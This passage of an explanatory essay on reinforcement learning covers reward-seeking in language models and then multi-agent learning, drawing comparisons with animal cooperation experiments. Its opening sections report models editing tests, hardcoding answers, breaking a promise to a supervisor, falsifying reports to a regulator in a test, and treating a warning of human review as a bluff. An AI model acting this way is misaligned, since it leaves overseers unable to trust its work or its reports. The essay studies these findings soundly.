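Getting a high reward, reasoning about the grader and valuing reward for itself are different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. A model that gets a high score by editing the tests instead of fixing its program may be acting out of habit, without reasoning about how it will be scored.

For this reason, Turner denies that the reward hacking seen in recent models refutes the 2022 essay. In almost all known cases, the model found an unintended solution to its task and did not try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner also warns against reading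 too much into a model writing "to get higher reward, I should do X". The phrase could be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of texts about AI, or a step towards some other goal.

Still, models have begun to reason about their graders a great deal. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that such reasoning increased while it trained o3 and newer models with reinforcement learning. The increase appeared in games and in tests of ability and alignment. The essay *demand characteristics* compares this to a known problem in psychology, in which participants guess an experiment's purpose and change their behaviour to fit. The experiment then measures their idea of the experiment instead of what it was designed to measure.

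*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether this reasoning affects what a model does. The prompt tells the model what kind of number to output but contains a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. The researchers compared the released o3 with two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved early and late in training. The late checkpoint followed the hint instead of the instruction more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It didn't follow the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt.

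The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the prompt warned that a person would review any violation, the model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

The released o3 had also gone through safety training, which may explain why it followed the hint less. One researcher commented below the post that this training clearly had not removed the tendency completely, and that the biggest open question was how much of it the training had merely hidden.

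### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, or write about the grader and then ignore it. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, therefore changed these beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

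The researchers trained the model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on this information. The researchers chose this method over describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test or not believe it.

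Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code, and the model starts to use them. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have concluded that users like single quotation marks. In early trials, the researchers found that models did make this kind of inference. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

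gap = (rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To study honesty, the researchers wrote documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. They gave o3 checkpoints a programming task that required a particular editing tool, but the model first had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

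| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. Without any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise in close to 87% of attempts, so the belief that the grader valued honesty accounted for most of the gap. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

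Højmark and colleagues also measured three harmless matters of coding style at four points in o3's training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming problems, for example, but mixed on longer ones.

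To check the method, the researchers applied it to models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice in short problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The method did less well with a model trained to please users. By this method, that model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, possibly because the training had not fully worked.

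Ringer concluded that a model's learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. The o3 results contradict this. A model can act on beliefs about its grader without seeing a score, much as a student can write what an examiner wants to read before getting any marks back.

The results may also count against Turner, but this is less clear. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and gave up the tool it needed. That looks like choosing reward over completing the task, which is how Turner defines a reward optimizer. But the model may also have had other reasons to be honest, and the documents had drawn its attention to honesty. In a more recent prediction, Turner set a stricter test. The agent must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in many settings, and it must try to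 influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it. This experiment did not test for tampering.

The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, because both kinds of model would side with the grader. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that had not yet had safety training. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards, but much weaker evidence that the model ultimately values reward.

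### Habits and goals in language models

The experiment resembles the outcome devaluation test for rats. Adams and Dickinson changed how much rats valued a food pellet, and Højmark and colleagues changed which action the model believed would earn a reward. Both then looked for a change in behaviour before the learner had received any reward or punishment for acting differently. A learner that stored only the strength of each action would have carried on as before, but the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour. A training method that has no model of the world can therefore produce a network that uses one.

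Other behaviour in language models looks more like that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist whatever the model learns about its situation, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts. The style of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is one example of a reflex. A user can convince the model that a phrase is annoying, and it can explain accurately why, but it keeps using the phrase. If it were trying to please the user, or even a grader that judged whether the user was pleased, it should stop.

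The essay followed reports that AI agents had hacked outside systems during training and tests. This surprised nostalgebraist because the same models almost never cheated in everyday work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on one set of tests that the evaluators at METR could not give it a meaningful score, yet it was reliably useful for designing and writing software. nostalgebraist proposes that models can tell when a task looks like a graded exercise, and that they pursue reward mainly on such tasks.

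Several readers disagreed, and some said that models regularly cheat in ordinary programming too. Another suggested that cheating depends on how long a model works without supervision. This reader described telling a model to keep going until a few hundred tests passed, and later finding that it had disabled 15 of them and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program. These are all personal impressions. Graded tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, so an experiment would have to vary grading and time without supervision separately to show which one matters.

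### What happens after training

A company normally stops changing a model's weights when it releases the model, whereas an animal keeps learning. If the biscuits stop, the dog gradually stops sitting on command, which psychologists call extinction. A model with frozen weights can't lose a habit this way, so a useless habit left over from training remains until the company trains a new version. The company may use people's ratings of the model's answers for that training, but the ratings don't change the version that gave the answers.

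A released model can still adapt within a conversation, because the earlier messages remain in its input. If a user complains about an answer, the complaint affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Some products also save notes and add them to the input of later conversations. But the weights stay the same, and the model loses the information when the text is no longer in its input.

A dog perceives the biscuit it is given and also learns from it. A training score changes a model's weights, but the model usually doesn't receive the score as input. It does receive a user's praise as input, but the praise doesn't change its weights.

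A score that does enter the model's input can have a strong effect, even with frozen weights. In another account based on one person's experience, nostalgebraist describes asking models to improve a piece of work while showing them a numerical score after each attempt. The models found loopholes in the scoring and neglected the purpose of the work. When nostalgebraist removed the scores and gave the model the scoring criteria as a guide, the results came closer to that purpose.

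Frozen weights also make it hard to predict what a reward-seeking model will do after release, when there may be no grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. A dog will learn to stop looking for biscuits where there are none, but a model with frozen weights will stop looking for a grader only if something in its input indicates that nobody is grading.

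## What changes when the environment contains other learners?

Unlike a lever, an opponent or partner may also be learning. When it is, the single-learner account no longer holds, even if every learner follows the rule it would use alone.

### Markov games

The standard mathematical model of this situation is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has several agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. The current state and their combined actions determine the probability of each next state. Each agent has its own reward, which depends on the same state and actions. With only one agent, this is the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning.

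The rules of a Markov game never change, but each agent controls only its own action. With two agents, the average immediate reward that agent 1 can expect from action a in state s is

R₁(s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) × r₁(s, a, b)

Here r₁(s, a, b) is agent 1's reward if the other agent takes action b, and π₂(b | s) is the probability that it does. The sum is over all the other agent's actions. If agent 2 is learning, π₂ changes, so the same action in the same state starts to earn agent 1 a different reward. The probabilities of reaching each next state change for the same reason. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Tuyls and Stone, in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, point out that it violates the Markov assumption behind most algorithms, that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

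A partner that follows a fixed rule doesn't cause this problem, even if its moves depend on the learner's. For example, a learner that remembers its own last move can treat a partner that always copies that move as a complicated lever.

An independent learner, which many papers call a naive learner, treats the other agents as part of the environment and ignores their learning. It loses the guarantees it would have alone. Q-learning finds the right values for a single learner because it averages many samples from the same fixed probabilities, but those probabilities can change when other agents learn. Suppose a player wins 1 point when its opponent shows heads and loses 1 point when the opponent shows tails. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time early in training and 30% later, the player's average over both periods is 0, but its expected score is now −0.4 points per round. A policy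 gradient update still points towards higher expected reward, but only against the policies the other agents had when the learner gathered its samples.

It also becomes unclear which policy the learner should converge to, because the best policy depends on what the others do. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that complex games usually have infinitely many equilibria. Some of these are much worse for everyone than others.

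### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time, because the opponent can exploit any other habit.

Let p be the matcher's probability of choosing heads and q the opponent's. The matcher's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the opponent's is the same number with the opposite sign. If both follow the gradient of their own expected reward with a step size of 0.05, the updates are

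p ← p + 0.2(q − 0.5)

q ← q − 0.2(p − 0.5)

The matcher moves towards the side its opponent favours, and the opponent moves away from the side the matcher favours. Suppose they start at p = 0.70 and q = 0.50. On the first update, the matcher has no reason to change, but the opponent does, so q falls to 0.46. Tails is now the better choice for the matcher, so p falls to 0.692 on the second update, and q falls again to 0.42.

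| Updates | Matcher's chance of heads (p) | Opponent's chance of heads (q) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

After 32 updates, the players have gone once around the equilibrium and are almost twice as far from it as when they started. Each update multiplies the squared distance, (p − 0.5)² + (q − 0.5)², by 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. A smaller step size brings this factor closer to 1, but it always stays above 1. Shrinking the step size therefore can't bring these two players to their equilibrium, although it lets Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe program settle on the best play against a fixed opponent.

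Over the full cycle, each player chooses heads about half the time, so their long-run averages are close to the equilibrium, but at nearly every moment one player is exploiting the other.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a version of this game in which players remember the previous round. In 50 runs with exact gradients, no pair ended up playing the equilibrium. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used PPO to train two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, against each other. The copies didn't settle on the equilibrium either, but oscillated around it, with average rewards close to zero.

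### The prisoner's dilemma

Two learners can also settle into stable behavior that leaves both worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose neither player remembers earlier rounds and both currently cooperate with the same probability.

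| Chance that each player cooperates | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting | Overall average per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Defecting earns a higher reward in every row, so each learner is right to defect more often. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls from 0.90 to 0.71 and then to 0.54, and reaches zero on the seventh update. Each player's average reward falls from 2.89 to 1.

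The first update shows how correct learning produces this result. By cooperating less, a player raises its own average reward by 0.36, but the other player makes the same change, which lowers the first player's by 0.63. A single learner that takes small enough steps along the exact gradient never lowers its expected reward, because nothing else changes when it updates. Like Sakai and Fukai's matching learners, each player ignores how its own choices affect later rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, those choices affect later rewards by changing what the other player does.

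If the players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, they can do better. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players earn 3 points each per round. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points once and then 1 point per round, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds.

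Independent learners rarely learn to cooperate through reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 per round for steady mutual cooperation and −2 for steady mutual defection, and discounted each successive round by only 4%. Their independent learners averaged −1.98. A likely reason is that cooperating is rewarded only if the partner already reciprocates. A new policy responds to its partner's last move almost at random, so defecting earns more, and once both players defect they seldom experience anything else.

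### Opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues proposed that each agent should account for how its policy affects the other agent's learning. They called the method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), and later researchers call the general approach opponent shaping.

An independent learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the opponent to take next. If each agent has one parameter and the opponent's step size is η, this adds approximately the following term to the gradient:

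η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first derivative measures how much agent 1 gains when the opponent's parameter rises. The second measures how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

In matching pennies, these derivatives are 4(p − 0.5) and −4 for the matcher. With η = 0.05, the extra term is −0.8(p − 0.5), which always pulls p back towards one half. The opponent's extra term has a similar effect on its strategy. With the same step size as before, each round now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.96 instead of 1.04, so the players spiral inwards. After 32 updates, the distance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.11. When an agent favours heads to exploit its opponent, the opponent learns to exploit that bias, and the extra term accounts for the resulting loss.

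In the prisoner's dilemma, the method helps only if players remember the last round, because otherwise one player's policy can't make cooperation worthwhile for the other. With this memory, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, both better than the result for two independent learners. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly.

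Each LOLA agent models its opponent as an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Each then updates as if it could shape the other without adapting in return. *COLA* (2022) aimed to remove this inconsistency.

### Extortion

Meulemans and colleagues explained why opponent shaping sometimes produces cooperation and sometimes exploitation. The most profitable strategy against an independent learner is a kind of extortion. For example, suppose a player cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With the payoffs in the table, a partner that always cooperates averages 1.8 points, one that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 1.7, and one that always defects averages 1. A partner that learns well will therefore always cooperate, and the extorter will average 3.8.

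When two extorters train against each other, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, and both end up cooperating. But to learn extortion in the first place, agents need partners whose learning they can observe. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups containing both learning-aware agents and short-sighted independent learners came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

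One language model can learn to extort another. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two independent copies of Gemma 2 on the prisoner's dilemma, and both then defected and scored 1 point per round. The researchers next had one copy update its weights after every game and the other only after a series of five games. The second copy also saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play changed its opponent. It ended up scoring 3.96 points per round, and its opponent scored 0.10.

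The opponent could have earned at least 1 point by always defecting, but it probably learned to defect so rarely that it had little chance to find this out. Shaping also helped both players in a game called the stag hunt, in which the best outcome requires both to take a risk. Two independent learners averaged 1.30 points each, while players averaged 3.96 each when one of them was a shaper. However, these experiments used one small model that could answer only with a single token, so they can't show what happens when agents negotiate in words.

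### Working out who the other player is

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without letting any of them watch another's training. The agents were sequence models, which take the whole record of the game so far as input, much as a language model takes the text so far. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple player with a fixed, randomly chosen rule. The agents weren't told which kind of player they were facing, so they had to work it out from its moves.

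Agents trained in this way came to cooperate with one another, even with an ordinary actor–critic algorithm. When the researchers told the agents whom they were playing, or removed the fixed players, the agents ended up defecting. The extra information prevented cooperation because an agent that knows its opponent from the start has no need to adapt during a game, so the opponent can't influence it by reacting to what it does.

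The researchers also tested the steps separately. An agent trained only against fixed players learned to identify each one and adapt to it within a single game, without any change to its weights. When they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extorters trained against each other then became cooperative. Each agent therefore plays both roles in Meulemans's mixed groups. It adapts quickly within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and slowly through training, which teaches it to extort.

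Weis and colleagues suggest that language model agents could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt to their input and train on varied tasks. This is consistent with the baseline in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, where two language models that trained only against each other ended up defecting. But the evidence for cooperation comes from small networks in one simple game.

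Other recent work confirms that ordinary independent learners defect and proposes different remedies. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent could give up 0.1 points so that another agent received 0.5. Agents trained with PPO stopped giving, although all of them would have gained if everyone gave. Agents that also learned to assign reputations to one another kept cooperating.

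*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses a teacher instead. The teacher switches between cooperating with its partner and working against it. It induced cooperation in independent learners that would otherwise have failed to cooperate, even with its policy frozen after training. A learner paired with this frozen teacher is effectively a single learner again, because the teacher's policy no longer changes. Cooperation also developed when the teacher and its partner were still learning at the same time, which is harder to explain this way.

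### Animals that learn together

Two programs that learn together are more fairly compared to a pair of animals learning together than to a rat alone with a lever. Psychologists have studied animals learning in pairs since Skinner.

In an experiment he described in 1962, Skinner put two pigeons in adjacent chambers separated by glass. Each bird had three keys, opposite the other bird's three. At any moment only one pair of keys worked, and both birds got food if they pecked that pair within half a second of each other. The pigeons learned to do this without further training, with one exploring the keys and the other following it. Ackerman and Lattal treat the experiment as an early demonstration that reinforcement can produce cooperation.

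Skinner concluded that the ordinary laws of learning are enough to explain cooperation. *An animal model of cooperating dyads* objects that experiments supporting this view kept social interaction between the animals to a minimum. The pigeons' task was also an easy case because neither bird could gain at the other's expense, even though each faced a changing environment as the other learned.

The prisoner's dilemma removes that advantage. According to Stevens and Stephens (2004), blue jays in an experiment published in 1995 did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but readily cooperated in a game with no temptation to cheat. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens then looked for conditions under which jays would keep cooperating (*Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2002). They put eight pairs in side-by-side compartments, where a bird chose by hopping to one of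 two perches. The bird under study got four food pellets if both cooperated, two if both defected, six if only it defected, and none if only its partner defected.

A jay that defects once against tit-for-tat gains two pellets immediately. If it then cooperates again, it loses four pellets on the next play because its partner retaliates. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if the bird values a pellet on the next play less than half as much as a pellet now. Stephens and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that animals can be this impatient, with estimates that the first second of delay reduces the value of food by as much as 50%.

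In half the conditions, the researchers therefore collected the pellets in a transparent box and released them after every fourth round. Four rounds of cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner then delivered 16 pellets at once, versus 12 for four rounds of defection. The partner either played tit-for-tat or always defected. Over 1,000 free choices, cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. Without accumulation, three of the eight birds kept cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, and the other five gradually stopped. The birds did not adopt tit-for-tat themselves, and still cooperated about half the time just after their partner had defected.

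These results agree with the theory of machine learners. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which independent reinforcement learners keep cooperating. One is that the learners value the future above immediate temptation. But patience alone isn't enough. Foerster's independent learners discounted the future very little and still defected, because neither had a partner that reliably reciprocated.

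The jays did have such a partner, because the experimenters controlled the second bird, the "stooge", using a light to show it the only perch it could use. Only one bird in each pair was learning, and it faced a fixed rule. The experiment therefore shows that a jay can learn to cooperate with a reciprocating partner, but not that two learning jays would learn to reciprocate.

In *Prisoner's dilemma and the free operant* (Keller, 2023), two pairs of pigeons pecked at keys in separate chambers. Each bird's choice of key set its partner's chances of food, as in a prisoner's dilemma. All four birds soon moved to the equilibrium, mutual defection, and did so again after Keller swapped the roles of the keys. In a second experiment with one pair, signals that showed each bird the other's choice made little lasting difference.

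The pigeons got the same poor result as independent learning programs, apparently for the same reason. Each bird responded correctly to its own rewards, yet both ended up with less food than they could have had. The number of learners therefore matters more in this comparison than whether they are animals or machines. A pigeon or a program can learn to do well against a fixed rule, but it may not do well when its partner is learning too.

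### When animals do cooperate

A few pigeons are too little evidence for Keller's conclusion that reinforcement and Nash's mathematics together account entirely for behaviour in repeated games. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, rats in repeated prisoner's dilemmas mostly end up not cooperating, but in some experiments both rats cooperated in almost half of the rounds. Their pattern of choices did not fit tit-for-tat.

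*Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* describes an experiment in which paired zebra finches took turns to cooperate or defect. Even impulsive pairs cooperated, though less than self-controlled ones. There were only four pairs, and the researchers first made sure that each pair had bonded. Unlike new policy networks, bonded birds begin the game with a relationship that may already favour cooperation.

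Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on the details of their learning rule. Gutnisky and Zanutto, in *Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Is Learned by Operant Conditioning Mechanisms*, simulated players with a model of conditioning based partly on the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Two copies of the model, learning separately, averaged 2.90 points per round over 1,000 rounds, close to the 3 points they would have earned by always cooperating. Earlier researchers had found that two Q-learning programs could not learn to cooperate.

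The model succeeds because it strengthens an action only when the expected reward is above a threshold. In the simulation, mutual defection earned a single point, which was too little to strengthen defection, so it never became a habit between two such players. A policy gradient learner, by contrast, compares the two actions and becomes more likely to choose the better one, even if both yield low rewards. When Gutnisky and Zanutto raised the reward for mutual defection, their model often defected too.

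Because of the same threshold, the model gets too little reward to learn anything against a player that always defects, so it continues to cooperate some of the time. Gutnisky and Zanutto therefore added a second mechanism, a running memory of the other player's defections. When this memory passes a certain level, the model defects. With their settings, that takes about 45 defections in a row. They accept that conditioning alone would not protect an animal from cheats, and propose looking for such a mechanism in animals that reciprocate. Their simulation shows that a conditioning rule can sustain cooperation between two learners, but not that animals use this rule.

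More recently, Johnson, Li and colleagues modelled an animal experiment in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning to understand Cooperation in Animals*. In the experiment, two rats get a reward only if both press a lever within a short time of each other. Blocking the rats' view had affected their success, so the simulated agents had to use an action to look at each other. To earn a high reward with this limited view, independently trained agents needed an internal model that predicted their partner's behaviour. Treating the partner as just another part of the environment was not enough. That rats use a similar model is still a hypothesis.

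## How does each member of a team learn from a shared reward?

Suppose a farmer has three dogs and feeds them all whenever the sheep end up in the pen. Under the law of effect, the food strengthens whatever each dog was doing, even if one of them was lying in the grass. Teams of AI agents often get a single score for a shared task too, and the training process has to turn that score into a separate learning signal for each agent. Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) call this step multi-agent credit assignment in *LangMARL*. Besides working out which action caused the reward, which is the problem Minsky named, the trainer also has to work out which agent caused it.

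### Noise from teammates

The simplest method gives every agent the team's whole score, which each agent uses as G in the REINFORCE update. This works on average because the effects of the other agents cancel out over many attempts, but larger teams need more attempts.

Suppose each agent makes either a good choice, which adds 1 point to the team's score, or a bad one, which adds nothing, and that all agents start by choosing at random. An attempt in which one particular agent chose well can still score lower than an attempt in which it chose badly, because its teammates' choices also vary. This never happens in a team of two, but it happens 14% of the time in a team of five and 42% of the time in a team of 101. In the largest team, a single comparison is little better than a coin toss, because the agent's own choice still adds only 1 point while the other 100 choices typically shift the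 score by about 5 points.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives an approximate general formula for the variance of one agent's update in a team of N:

variance ≈ σ²(self) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

The first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from everyone else's. To keep the update equally accurate as the team grows, the trainer has to increase the number of attempts in proportion to the team's size.

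Learning can be harder still when a team scores only if all its members choose correctly. Ten agents choosing at random between two actions will then score, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analysed a simple cooperative task with two actions per agent and found that the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially as the team grows.

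### Free-riding

A shared score also rewards agents that did nothing useful. *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one language model proposes an answer and another reviews it. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer and the proposer keeps it anyway, the team succeeds and the reviewer gets a reward for its mistake. Such accidents would even out over many attempts if good reviews led to better answers. But if the proposer usually ignores the reviewer, good and bad reviews receive almost the same reward, so training does little to improve them. TRACER therefore scores the reviewer on whether its judgement was right and the proposer on whether its answer was right. This works only when the trainer can check each role separately.

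*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found free-riding in a pair of language models in which one planned and the other carried out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model often wrote blanks at intermediate steps and left the work to the planner, and the pair then got the answer wrong. The reasoning model's steps also had less measured influence on the text that followed than they had before training. Better instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

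### The difference reward

One remedy is to ask how the team would have done without the agent. The difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have got without that agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(team) − G(team without agent i)

Suppose a team of three scores 10. Without the first agent it would have scored 4, so that agent's credit is 10 − 4 = 6. Without the second it would have scored 3, so the second agent's credit is 7. Without the third it would still have scored 10, so the third agent's credit is 0 and it gains nothing by free-riding. The credits add up to 13 rather than 10 because the first two agents depend on each other, and each gets credit for what they achieve together. The credits can also add up to less than the team's score. If two agents do the same essential job, removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0, even though the team would fail if both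 were removed.

The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an action that raises the team's score raises the agent's credit by the same amount. The subtracted score works like the baseline in REINFORCE, but it removes the variation that teammates cause. In the example with 101 agents, subtracting the score of the other 100 leaves only the agent's own score of 0 or 1.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied rewards of this kind in 2001. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that compares the agent's action with its usual behaviour instead of with the agent being absent. Suppose the team would score 10 after the agent's action A and 5 after B, and the agent chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. The average score is then 8, so choosing A earns a credit of 2 and choosing B earns −3. Researchers call the average a counterfactual baseline because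 it includes the results of actions that the agent didn't take.

To find out what those results would have been, Foerster and another group of colleagues published COMA in 2018. It trains a central network, or critic, to estimate the team's value for each action an agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same. The critic has to cover every combination of actions, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations.

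Value decomposition, which other researchers developed at about the same time, avoids this by assuming a simple structure. In its simplest form, each agent has its own value estimate, and the estimates add up to the team's value:

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃

Training adjusts all the agents' estimates together until their sum predicts the team's score. Each agent can then choose the action with the highest value by its own estimate, without knowing what the others will do.

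This closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with agents in place of cues. Both subtract the sum of the predictions from the outcome and use that one error to update every prediction. Suppose two agents have values that add up to 10, and the team keeps scoring 10. If a third agent joins with a value of 0, the error is zero and the newcomer gets no credit, much as Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about the added light. That is correct if the newcomer contributes nothing. But if all three start together and never vary what they do, they share the 10 points equally even if one contributes nothing, because only variation in their actions can show which agents matter.

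A simple sum also can't represent some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two agents score a point only if they go through different doors. While both choose at random, each door leads to a point half the time, so neither agent learns to prefer either door.

### Training only the manager

Few of these methods have carried over to language models so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed research up to July 2026 and found 56 methods whose main contribution was a new way to assign credit when training language models, but only four of them were for teams.

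Kimi K2.5, the best-documented industrial system, avoids most of the problem. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built it to divide large tasks among copies of itself. One copy, the orchestrator, can create subagents, give each a part of the task and combine their results. According to Moonshot's announcement, the orchestrator can run up to 100 subagents, with up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, while the subagents run from earlier saved weights that stay frozen. The report says the subagents are frozen because training them together with the orchestrator is unstable, and because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did. The orchestrator treats the frozen subagents' results like the output of any other tool. This brings back the single-learner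 case, because nothing else in the orchestrator's environment learns.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot added the first term, r(parallel), because an orchestrator rewarded only for results can settle into doing everything itself, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that rarely delegates gets little chance to learn how to do it well, so r(parallel) rewards it for creating subagents. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term, r(finish), rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. These two extra rewards are a form of shaping. Like Skinner's rewards for the early steps, they end once they have served their purpose, as Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and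 λ₂ to zero during training.

Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, which it measures in critical steps. For each stage of the work, it counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage takes 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps reduces the count to 21, but adding idle subagents does not reduce it.

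On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the team reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The team's final score was 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the team scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. The report doesn't compare this team with one whose subagents were also trained, so these results don't show which approach works better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce its training.

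### Running the team again

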